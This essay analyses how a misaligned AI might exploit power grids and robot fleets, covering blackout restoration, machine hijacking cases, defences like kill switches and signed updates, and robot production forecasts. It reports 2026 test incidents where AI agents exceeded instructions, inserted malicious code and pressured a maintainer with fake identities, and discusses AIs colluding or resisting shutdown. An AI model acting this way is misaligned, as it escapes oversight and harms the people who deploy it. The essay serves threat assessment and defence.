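Most power stations need electricity from outside to start. After a total blackout, operators begin with black-start stations, which can start without it, or bring in power from a neighbouring grid. They then reconnect customers and generators a few at a time, because reconnecting too many of either at once would upset the balance of supply and demand again.

*Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin et al., 2025) describes how Portugal used a 990 MW gas power station to restore power in the north, while a hydroelectric station and a connection to Spain helped restore it in the south. Spain relied mainly on its own gas and hydroelectric stations, and also received up to 2 GW from France and 900 MW from Morocco. Spain's four running nuclear reactors shut down safely and could not help with the restoration, and emergency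 generators ran their cooling systems.

Power Magazine reports that several attempts to restart parts of Spain's grid independently failed, so operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Some black-start equipment was hard to start, and voice communication failed at local grid companies and power stations. At about 11 p.m., Spain was meeting only 51% of its demand. The collapse had taken about 90 seconds, but restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

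An attacker could slow recovery from a blackout. Soltan and colleagues found in simulations that a sudden increase in demand could disrupt a grid while operators were restarting it. A restarted section is small at first, so switching on even a modest number of heaters could unbalance it. If an AI kept access to the heaters, it might interrupt repeated attempts to restart the grid. But operators choose which districts to reconnect, and they could leave a suspicious one until last.

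### Crews, transformers and fuel

The Iberian blackout left most equipment intact, so staff mainly had to restart it. Physical damage would take much longer to repair. Large transformers can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and buyers have recently had to wait two years or more for new ones. Utilities keep spares, but each has to suit the substation's voltage and layout. Crews also have to move it there with special vehicles, connect it and test it.

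A grid needs this kind of work even when nobody attacks it. Crews cut back trees, replace insulators and repair lines that storms have brought down in remote places. Gas power stations need a steady supply of gas through pipelines, and coal power stations need deliveries by train or ship. Nuclear reactors can run for a year or two before refuelling, but they need operators and maintenance staff during that time.

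Software could direct much of this work, and drones could find many of the faults. But the repairs require the kind of physical skill that makes replacing a data centre's cooling pump hard for robots, and they often have to be done on steep hillsides in bad weather. An AI that controlled every breaker in a country could therefore cause a blackout immediately, but would still need people to keep the grid running in the months that followed.

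### Would backup power spare the AI?

Large data centres usually have batteries that last for minutes and diesel generators with fuel for a day or two. These would get an AI through a blackout like the one in Spain. A longer outage would require fuel deliveries. A data centre using 100 MW would burn roughly 650,000 litres of diesel a day, about 20 tanker lorries' worth. The refineries, fuel depots and drivers that supplied it would also be affected by the blackout.

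Some AI companies have built gas turbines beside their data centres, which removes the need for fuel tankers. The turbines still need maintenance and a pipeline to supply the gas. Some pipelines use electric compressors to push the gas along, so a blackout could cut off the fuel.

A blackout would be less likely to stop a data centre that had its own solar panels and batteries. If panels at a sunny site average a quarter of their maximum output, a 100 MW data centre would need at least 400 MW of panels. It would also need about 1,400 megawatt-hours of batteries to run through a 14-hour night, and more for cloudy weather. Companies can already build systems of this size. An AI with one such site could survive a regional blackout for months or longer, depending on how soon its cooling equipment and inverters failed.

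An AI whose copies had been running in hundreds of data centres would still lose most of its computing power and income if it survived at only one site. It might accept that loss if it expected people to shut it down anyway. It would have much less reason to risk it if it were planning to wait and gain power gradually.

### Would selective outages spare it?

An AI could try to cut off other customers and leave its data centres running. Utilities already do something similar when they are short of power, disconnecting districts in turn while protecting hospitals. An AI that controlled the right breakers could do this without crashing the whole grid, provided it also kept generation in balance with the remaining demand.

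However, the data centres depend on some of the customers that the AI would cut off. The centres need telephone and internet connections, and often water for cooling, and their staff need fuel and transport to get to work. El País, quoted by Carbon Brief, reported that the Iberian blackout paralysed telecommunications, roads, railway stations and airports, though hospitals kept working. An AI could keep running all the services that the data centres need and still black out homes and shops. That might frighten people, but it would leave them the services they needed to resist the AI.

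Attacking a distant grid would be safer for the AI. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that the rest of Europe's grid automatically separated from Spain and Portugal and kept running. An AI with all its data centres in North America could cause a similar blackout without losing its own power. It might later have trouble buying goods from the affected region, but a few hours' interruption would rarely matter for chips that last for years.

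AI's dependence on electricity therefore gives it a strong reason not to cause a long worldwide blackout, but a much weaker reason not to cause a short one on a grid its data centres don't use. It also makes some threats less credible. People who knew where the data centres were might not believe that an AI would shut down the grid supplying them, but a city on another continent would have less reason to doubt a threat to its own grid.

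## Whether AI could seize the machines and people could take them back

To threaten a distant city's power grid, an AI would have to control the equipment that runs it and keep control while people tried to take it back. The same is true of cars, drones and robots. An AI could gain control if the owner gave it the job of running the machines, if it broke into a machine or its management system, or if it corrupted a software update that machines then installed as usual.

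*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly distinguishes robots that an AI operates directly from cyberattacks, which need no physical access to the equipment. One of its examples is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. Its makers are not known to have used AI, but the worm showed that software can take over industrial equipment against the owners' wishes.

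### When the owner puts the AI in charge

An AI that a company has chosen to run its robots already has the credentials to control them, so it doesn't need to hack anything. Security software won't detect anything unusual until the commands themselves look strange. Each company that automates its fleet this way adds to the number of machines AI can command, even if nobody's security gets worse.

The handover can also be gradual. A company might start with an AI that only gives advice, then let it act with a person's approval, and later require approval only in unusual cases. It would have practical reasons for each step. If 1,000 robotaxis each gave 24 rides a day, as Waymo's do in California, the management system would assign a ride every 3.6 seconds on average, too often for a person to check each one properly. People can realistically approve only rare and important commands, such as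 new driving software for the whole fleet, and have to rely on fixed limits for everything else.

*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026), a paper about the risks to businesses, treats a company's own AI agents as a danger separate from criminals who use AI. The agents may have too much autonomy, unclear goals or weak approval rules. The paper recommends human approval, restricted tools, records of what each agent did and a way to reverse its changes. Reversal is less useful for machines than for office software, because no one can undo a collision the way they can restore a deleted file.

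An outsider might also target the AI that the owner trusts. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes "AI agent traps", in which something an agent meets online exploits a weakness and leads the agent to take actions nobody intended. A misaligned AI that couldn't get into a robot fleet might therefore be able to trick the AI running the fleet.

### Machines that researchers have taken over

Outsiders have already taken control of cars and robots, mostly to show manufacturers that they could. In 2015, researchers turned off a moving car's engine over the internet, Fortune (2015) reported. Fiat Chrysler (FCA) recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to install software that would keep hackers out of the engine, steering and other systems. FCA said it knew of no injuries, but acknowledged in *Important Safety Recall*, its letter to owners of one Jeep model, that unauthorised access could have caused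 a crash without warning.

Fiat Chrysler fixed the problem in two stages. MotorwayAmerica's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million vehicles to install anti-hacking software* (2015) reports that the company first blocked remote access to some vehicle systems at the network level, which required nothing from owners or dealers. Updating the cars took much longer. *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, shows that 38% of the vehicles had the new software by the October 2015 report, two months after the company began notifying owners, and 80% had it by July 2016. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) puts the figure at almost 99% by July 2017. About 19,000 vehicles still lacked the update, including some whose owners the company couldn't reach.

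Flaws in robots can be even harder to fix. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed one that affected two four-legged and two humanoid models made by Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control. The researchers said that an infected robot could automatically find and take over other Unitree robots nearby. They published only a demonstration that restarted a robot, so this spreading is plausible, but they have not shown it publicly. Bluetooth usually reaches tens of metres, so the danger would be greatest in buildings with many of these robots.

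Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Makris warned that an attacker could meanwhile have disabled a robot's ability to install new software without its user knowing. In that case, an update would not be enough to regain control of the robot.

Unitree has had similar problems before and since. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that anyone who found a public web service could see the locations of the company's Go1 robot dogs and watch through their cameras. An attacker could also take full control of a dog whose owner had never changed the default password. In August 2026, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed two more ways to gain full control of a version of the G1 humanoid. According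 to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), Unitree had already fixed a flaw in its online service that let one customer reach other customers' robots, but no software version had been confirmed to fix the flaws in the robots themselves.

#### Seven thousand vacuum cleaners

In the largest of these cases, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to drive his DJI robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller and used an AI coding tool to learn how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that the servers gave him owner-level access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch their cameras, listen through their microphones and, he says, draw up floor plans of strangers' homes. TechSpot adds that the same servers handled several thousand portable power stations,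 bringing the total above 10,000 devices.

DJI sent out two automatic updates to fix the flaw, on 8 and 10 February 2026. In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI says that it found the flaw in late January, that two researchers then reported it independently, and that it saw no evidence of misuse. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, argues that AI coding tools make it much easier for people with less technical knowledge to find such flaws. That seems likely, though Azdoufal is weak evidence because he writes software for a living.

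Recovery depends partly on where the flaw is. A flaw in a company's servers can expose every machine at once, but the company can also fix it for all of them at once, as DJI did within weeks. A flaw in the machines themselves may give an attacker fewer of them, but each one stays vulnerable until it gets its own update.

### What AI models can do in tests

Azdoufal used AI as an assistant, but some newer models can carry out long attacks without step-by-step help. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with built-in weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in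 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

Another range, "Cooling Tower", is more relevant to physical machines. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and failed to complete the range, so the result showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model later finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

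Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run plant. The model started with access to the network, no defenders tried to stop it, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. A model completes a range by reaching a goal once, so the ranges also didn't test whether it could keep control of a factory's machines after the engineers noticed.

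AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded that trend.

More recent models have gone further. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, found that the model consistently exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Astra scored 52% for evasion, almost the same as the 51% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If that score reflects how well the models avoid detection, Astra is much better than its predecessor at breaking in but hardly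 better at staying hidden, which an AI would need to do to keep a stolen fleet.

### AI agents that broke out of tests in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests meant to stay contained. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) reports that OpenAI models working on a benchmark accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work.

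AISI had its own incident later that month. It was comparing two cyber ranges and says it tested seven models in 122 runs. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' safety filters for cyber misuse. According to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*, AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident in about an hour. It later identified 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs.

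Some of those actions resemble the corrupted-update route. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. Robot makers build much of their software from open-source code. If a maintainer approved a malicious change, manufacturers might unknowingly send it to customers' machines in their own updates.

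The agents are not known to have moved physical equipment in either incident. This is only mildly reassuring, because they were working on digital tasks and had no obvious reason to move anything. The incidents are better evidence about whether agents will go beyond their instructions than about what they could do to a factory.

### Which defences work against which kind of access

An isolated network has no connection to the internet, so an outsider can't send commands to its machines. But the owner can't monitor the machines remotely, and someone has to carry in each update. That person can also carry in malware, which is probably how Stuxnet got into Iran's enrichment plant. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of a robot security company, told IEEE Spectrum that Unitree owners should isolate their robots at home in a similar way, by using a separate Wi-Fi network and turning off Bluetooth.

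A digital signature on an update lets a machine check that the software came from its maker and that nobody has changed it since. This blocks forged updates, but a signature can't show whether the maker's own software is safe. In 2020, investigators found that hackers had inserted malicious code into updates from SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software. SolarWinds had unknowingly signed the infected updates, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. An AI that helped write a robot maker's software could insert malicious code without having to break in.

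Hardwired limits are physical features that software can't change, such as a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, or a motor too weak to crush a hand. They only work if they are separate from the control software. In 2017, hackers who attacked a Saudi petrochemical plant reached its emergency shutdown system, which was programmable. Robots with tools pose another problem, since AI with physical access to its own hardware could remove the safety mechanisms on its body, as Alt and colleagues warn.

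An emergency stop usually cuts the power to a machine's motors when someone presses a button. This works well for a factory arm with a worker nearby, but it would make a drone fall and might make a walking robot fall on somebody. If nobody can reach a machine, people can switch off its chargers instead. A humanoid with a two-hour battery would stop within two hours of its last charge, but a robotaxi might keep going for most of a day.

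| Defence | Against an AI that the owner put in charge | Against an AI that breaks in | Against a corrupted update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated network | Little help if the AI runs inside it | Strong | Partial, since updates still have to get in |
| Signed updates | Little help against ordinary commands | Partial: blocks unofficial software | Strong, unless the maker signs the bad code |
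| Hardwired limits | Reduce the harm each machine can do | The same | The same |
| Emergency stop | Works if a person can reach it | The same | The same |
| Cutting off charging | Works once the battery is empty | The same | The same |

The physical defences work however the AI gained command, because they don't depend on recognising who sent an order. But they need people near the machines, or at least in control of the electricity. An AI that ran both the robots and the building's power supply would weaken these defences.

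### RAND's safeguards and what they would cost

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND propose rules that would build some of these defences into every mobile robot. One would require robots to accept updates only by cable at a charging station. They argue that this would also ensure regular updates, because a robot has to charge.

If machines accepted updates only through their charging cables, some would wait much longer than others for an urgent fix. A warehouse robot that charges every day would get it within a day, but a drone stored in a cupboard might wait for months. Manufacturers would also have to secure the charging stations, because updates would pass through them. The cable would not stop a corrupted update that the manufacturer had signed and sent to the stations itself.

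RAND also suggests that each robot carry a receiver that can trigger a safe shutdown. The robot's first priority would be to avoid people, then to avoid critical infrastructure, and then to reach a place where it could wait for repair. This is better than simply stopping, which left robotaxis stranded in traffic in Wuhan. But avoiding people takes working sensors and software, and an AI that had replaced the software might ignore the signal. To be dependable, the receiver would need its own circuit that could cut the motors if the robot didn't follow the shutdown order. This would make each robot cost more, and the circuit could cause accidents by tripping at the wrong moment.

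Limits on speed, strength and range of movement would reduce the harm from any kind of takeover. RAND gives the example of a care robot with a weak grip, which could not pinch someone it was lifting. The same limit might make a robot useless for loosening bolts, so regulators would have to set limits for each type of job.

RAND's most ambitious proposals would restrict the AI itself. One would keep artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any intellectual task a person can) out of the systems that control mobile robots, and use narrower AI for navigation and specific tasks. Another would forbid such AI from writing or downloading a robot's control software without direct human authorisation and supervision. These rules would cover owners who willingly hand over control, but they would also be among the most expensive. Companies want general-purpose robots because they can handle unfamiliar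 work, and a country that banned the most capable controllers might lose business to one that didn't.

Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge most of these difficulties. They say few if any broad restrictions would leave competitiveness unharmed, companies might obey the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, and inspectors could struggle to check so many robots. They want governments to act early because designs are cheaper to change before millions of robots depend on them. That argument is persuasive for humanoids but comes too late for the five million industrial robots already in factories.

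### The risk of a fleet-wide stop command

RAND wants authorised people to be able to take over a malfunctioning or hijacked robot through an encrypted wireless channel. Alt and colleagues point out that without such a channel, shutting down a fleet could require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. They add that a permanent connection to every robot creates its own security risk.

If an owner can stop every robot with one command, that command is worth stealing. The risk also depends on what else the channel that carries the command can do. A thief who can only stop the robots can cause disruption but can't use them to guard a building or repair a server, while a channel that can also steer the robots or replace their software gives the thief control of the whole fleet.

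Owners can reduce the danger by dividing the fleet. Suppose a company splits 100,000 robots into 100 groups, each with a separate key. Someone who steals one key can command only 1,000 robots. But in an emergency the company has to find and use 100 keys, and if it keeps them all in one system for convenience, it loses most of the benefit. It could also require two people to approve a fleet-wide command, which would make theft harder but slow the response to a real attack.

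Machines could also be designed to work only while they receive regular permission. A jammed signal or a network fault could then halt the fleet as easily as its owner could, as with robotaxis that stop when they lose contact. A sudden stop would be a nuisance for a lawnmower but could be fatal for an ambulance or a ventilator, so no single rule would suit every machine.

### When defenders use equally capable AI

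AI can help both attackers and defenders. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents will lower the cost of attacks tailored to each victim, because the agents can study a system after getting in and adapt to what they find. Tailoring matters for physical equipment, since two factories may use the same robots in very different ways.

Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws first. AISI spent two weeks using leading models to search a test copy of its research platform for configuration mistakes, and found and fixed several real problems. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a similar pilot that the British government ran across departments. According to Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications*, the departments fixed all the critical flaws the pilot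 found, and human experts still checked the findings, set priorities and managed the repairs.

The security company NCC Group thinks defenders also have better access to AI, because they can openly use the most capable models while attackers have to hide what they are doing. This advantage might not last long. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in its cyber tests, and reported in July 2026 that the gap had narrowed. The argument also depends on the attacker being a person or group looking for a model to use, but a misaligned AI might itself be one of the leading models.

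#### Why slow repairs favour the attacker

Even if both sides had the same AI and found the same flaw on the same day, the attacker would often have an advantage against physical machines. The attacker needs only one working method, while the defender has to write a fix, check that it doesn't make the machines dangerous, and install it on all of them. Releasing the fix can also help the attacker, who can compare the new software with the old to see what changed. AI speeds up that comparison, but installing the fix can still depend on car owners visiting a dealer.

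In the Jeep recall, almost 880,000 vehicles still lacked the new software two months after the company began writing to owners, and about 280,000 still lacked it the following summer. An AI that could turn a published fix into an attack within a day would have found most of the fleet unpatched. The block at the network level protected those cars in the meantime, and a company can use the same approach whenever an attack has to pass through equipment the company controls. Such a block wouldn't help much against an attack that spreads from robot to robot by Bluetooth.

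Machines also stay in use for a long time relative to how quickly AI improves. If AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months held for two years, AI models would complete cyber tasks about 34 times as long as they could at the start. A robot that was reasonably secure when it left the factory would face much stronger attackers within those two years, and many industrial machines run for decades. The trend may not continue, but manufacturers that stop supporting old machines are relying on it to slow down.

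Makers can also use AI to look for flaws before a machine goes on sale, when fixing them is cheap and nobody has to visit a dealer. New machines might then be much harder to break into than today's. Better hacking also can't make a motor stronger or turn on an unplugged charger. The attacker's advantage is therefore greatest with old, networked machines that have few physical limits and no working way to receive updates.

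#### Giving the defending AI control

Letting AI install fixes as well as write them would speed up repairs, but an AI with permission to change the software on every machine would control the whole fleet. If it were misaligned, it could use that permission to seize the machines it was meant to protect. GovTech Review reported that after the Hugging Face incident, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, urged care in deploying AI agents for cyber defence.

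A company could have one AI look for flaws and propose fixes, while people, with help from a different AI, test the fixes and decide which to install. Separating the jobs this way would take hours or days longer. It would also fail if the two AIs worked together against the company, so the second would ideally come from another developer and run on systems that the first couldn't reach.

### Restoring hijacked machines

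Stopping a hijacked fleet is usually quicker than making it safe to use again. If the robots are in people's homes, a public warning could lead a million owners to switch theirs off in an evening, provided the robots didn't resist. Current robot vacuums could do little to stop their owners, but a strong humanoid robot might be able to.

Restoring the robots would take longer if the attacker had blocked new software, as Makris warned was possible. Suppose a technician needs half an hour to connect to each robot, erase its software and install a clean copy. A hundred technicians working 40 hours a week could restore 10,000 robots in just over a week. A million robots would take them more than two years. Owners could do some of this themselves if makers supplied a simple reset that the robot's own software couldn't block. But the maker would first have to find out how the attacker got in, or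 the clean copy would have the same flaw.

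## How soon there could be enough capable machines

How soon there could be enough machines depends on what an AI would use them for. A few thousand existing vehicles can disrupt a city. A million hijacked robots would take years to restore, but manufacturers have so far built far fewer than a million humanoids. Running AI's whole supply chain without people might take a billion robots of a kind nobody has built yet.

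### How many machines each use would take

Some cities already have enough software-controlled machines for a misaligned AI to cause disruption. About 100 stalled robotaxis obstructed roads across part of Wuhan, and simulations of Britain's grid suggest that half a million heaters switching on together could force power cuts. More machines would put more places at risk.

Military planning gives a rough idea of how many machines it would take to coerce a population. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual recommended 20 to 25 troops for every 1,000 residents. At the lower ratio, an AI would need 200,000 machines for a country of ten million people and about 160 million for the whole world. Keeping only TSMC's roughly 80,000 employees at work might take 1,600.

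These numbers are crude, because soldiers can question witnesses and search houses, which robots do badly if at all. But the guards wouldn't have to be humanoid. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025, many for inspection and security, and that output was doubling every ten months. At that rate there could be 200,000 within a couple of years. It is much less clear when such robots could guard a hostile city, or who would arm them.

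Sustaining AI without any people takes the most machines: millions on Cotra's estimate, or 100 million to a billion on Lee's.

### A thousand workers or tens of millions

Cotra expects milestones short of full self-sufficiency to matter more for policy. In her debate with Lee, she asked about an AI population that a thousand unskilled workers with cameras and earpieces could sustain. Lee thought it would need tens of millions of such workers.

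Lee was counting all the bodies doing physical work, human or robot, while Cotra was counting only the people. She explained that she also expected millions of robots, with people doing only the odd jobs left over, as in today's almost fully automated factories. Lee still thought thousands of people would be too few, because those jobs are so scattered.

By a rough calculation, Cotra's version requires more automation than Lee expects. Suppose AI now depends on 30 million people, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions. Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99% of a typical job, which would still leave work for 300,000 to 1.5 million people. To get down to 1,000, machines would have to do more than 99.99% of the work. If the AI industry also grew tenfold, 95 to 99% automation would leave it needing 3 to 15 million people, which is close to Lee's view.

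The same leftover work matters much less for growth. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that if people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people whose other tasks had been automated could take on the remaining ones. But an AI in that position would still depend on as many people as before, so it could become very rich and well armed without getting any closer to independence.

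Lee's forecasts imply that a society of directed workers would be possible around 2066 or earlier, a decade or more before his median date for full self-sufficiency. Cotra would presumably expect it some years before 2036.

### How long it takes to reach a million or a billion

If manufacturers make 10,000 humanoids in the first year and double their output every year, they will have made 10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1) after n years. The total reaches a million in about 7 years and 100 million in about 13. If output triples each year, reaching those totals takes about 5 and 9 years.

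| Total robots made | What they might be enough for | Years if output doubles from 10,000 | Years if output triples from 10,000 | Years if output doubles from 50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000 | Guarding a country of ten million people | 4.4 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 1 million | Sustaining AI, on the lowest reading of Cotra's "millions" | 6.7 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 million | Sustaining AI, on a higher reading | 10.0 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
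| 100 million | Sustaining AI, on Lee's lower figure | 13.3 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| 1 billion | Sustaining AI, on Lee's higher figure | 16.6 | 11.1 | 14.3 |

The last column is the most realistic for 2026, because Counterpoint's counts add up to about 38,000 shipments in the first nine months. If annual production doubled every year, the total number of humanoids made since the start of 2026 would reach 200,000 during 2028, ten million in 2033, 100 million at the end of 2036 and a billion in 2040. But these dates assume that the robots made in 2026 are good enough to count.

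Annual doubling from 10,000 would take 13 to 17 years to reach Lee's range, so the 10 to 20 years he allows after a working prototype is not especially pessimistic about manufacturing. He and Cotra disagree much more about when to start counting those years.

Established kinds of robot are growing in number much more slowly. The number of industrial robots in factories grew by 9% in 2025. At that rate, it would double in about eight years and rise from the current five million to 100 million in about 35 years.

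#### Allowing for breakdowns

The table counts every robot ever made as if it still worked. If each one instead lasted three years, the number still working would reach 100 million only about two months later than the table shows, because when output doubles annually, seven-eighths of all the robots ever made are less than three years old. Breakdowns would matter more once growth stopped, since keeping 100 million robots in service would then take 33 million new ones every year.

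Very fragile robots would cause a serious delay even during rapid growth. If nobody repaired them and they lasted only a week, like the one with the worn elbow motor in Lee's example, it would take about 20 years to have 100 million working at once.

### What would limit the factories

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. At that pace, manufacturers would make 64,000 in 2026, somewhat more than Counterpoint's figures suggest. If the trend continued, there would be about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière consider this projection very speculative, because most buyers so far have wanted robots for research or publicity.

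They also consider what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work and demand suddenly became almost unlimited at the end of 2027. Wars give some idea of how quickly industry could respond. US production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the surge of the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. However, the US synthetic rubber industry took four years to build up from almost nothing, even with huge government investment.

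Most robot parts are plentiful, but there is a shortage of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Even if every reducer the world makes went into humanoids, that would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year. More complex hands, like those on Tesla's latest Optimus robot, could triple the number each robot needs. But makers don't need clean rooms to produce reducers, and Chinese companies are already expanding.

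Denain and Rivière think that, given the limits on both parts and factories, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Making 10 million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas.

If robot production in 2031 were between 1.5 and 10 million and then doubled every year, the total built would pass 100 million between 2034 and 2037. That is close to Cotra's date for self-sufficient AI. But the calculation assumes robots can do most manual work by the end of 2027, and each year of delay would push the result back by about a year.

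### AI 2027 and the conversion of car factories

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers would run the expansion. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, superintelligent AI runs it instead. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's founder, explained his reasoning in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (80,000 Hours, 2025).

Kokotajlo expects superintelligent AIs to concentrate on robotics once their lack of physical power holds them back. The company that owned the AIs would buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert the factories to make robots, which use similar parts. It would want mining, construction and factory robots as well as humanoids, because the aim would be to build more factories. At first it would also pay millions of people to work in special economic zones, with AIs coaching unskilled workers through their phones.

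He thinks this could happen about five times as fast as US industry mobilised in the Second World War. Fighter production then grew 2.8-fold each year. If robot output grew that much every fifth of a year, an annual rate of 50,000 would become more than eight million within a year. That looks too fast for the first year, because most of it would pass before the first converted factories opened. Denain and Rivière say that building a new factory takes at least six to nine months in China, and that converting a US car plant can take six to ten.

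Kokotajlo has also pushed back his median forecast for superintelligence, from 2027 when *AI 2027* came out to 2029 by the time of the interview in September 2025. The robot economy he forecasts would presumably start later too.

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimates how many robots the car industry could make. He calculates that the industry produces 135 billion kilograms of cars a year. If half of that capacity could go into robots weighing 80 kilograms each, it could make about 840 million a year, which he rounds to a billion. He thinks reaching that output might be possible in under five years, but would take much longer without the car factories.

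Readers discussing *How quickly could robots scale up* on the forum LessWrong objected that people would still want cars and that robots need a greater variety of motors and joints. The shortage of planetary reducers shows how serious the second problem is. At six per humanoid, building 840 million robots a year would take about five billion reducers, but Denain and Rivière put current annual production at about three million. A car plant has plenty of metal, floor space and trained staff, but comparing cars and robots by weight is a poor way to estimate the supply of scarce parts.

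### Forethought's two estimates of a one-year doubling

Converted factories could increase production only until they reached full capacity. Forethought estimates how fast robots and factories could keep multiplying after that if they no longer needed human labour. Its two estimates, which assume today's machinery and a large supply of AI to control it, both give a doubling time of about a year.

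The first compares what US factories produce with what they cost. Manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so if factories made only more factories, they would take about two years to produce their own value. Forethought's note gives both figures in billions, which must be a mistake, because Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* puts the buildings and equipment of all US businesses at about $27 trillion. The mistake doesn't affect the result, which depends only on the ratio.

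Forethought expects the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh the cost of robots. Better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, while the time it takes to build complex factories would lengthen it. After these corrections, Forethought estimates a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

The original estimate of two years assumes that new factories start producing only once the doubling is complete, but they could start sooner. With continuous reinvestment, the same figures give a doubling time of about 1.4 years. The estimate also leaves out the need to replace worn-out equipment and to build the mines and power stations that factories depend on, which would make doubling slower.

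Forethought's second estimate compares a humanoid's earnings with its cost. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and Forethought assumes AI would make it twice as productive as the average worker, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

A doubling time of five months is too short, because the price of a robot covers only a small share of the factory that made it. If a company normally spreads the cost of a factory over ten years, doubling production in one year makes that part of the cost ten times as high. Building factories in weeks would also be extremely expensive. These corrections raise the estimate to one or two years, and cheaper AI labour lowers it to about one year. Forethought gives this method less weight than the first.

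### Wages, materials and building time

The $240,000 figure is optimistic for today's robots. Charging breaks could limit a humanoid to about twice as many hours as a person, rather than three times. If it is also only as productive as an average worker, its work is worth $80,000 a year and it pays for itself in 15 months. If it worked half as fast, that would take two and a half years, and a robot with a three-year life would then be nearly worn out. The value of its work would probably also fall as more robots competed for the same jobs.

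A robot's price has little effect on how fast a whole economy could grow. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour worth $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks, but his automated economy still takes about a year to double because most of what it has to build is machinery, factories and power stations, not robots. When he assumes that robots and the computing they need cost ten times as much, the doubling time rises to just over two years.

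Binder's method covers the mines and power stations that Forethought's factory estimate leaves out. He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore needed to make a dollar's worth of aluminium. Other tables show how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. He uses both sets of tables to calculate the fastest the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything and robots did all the work.

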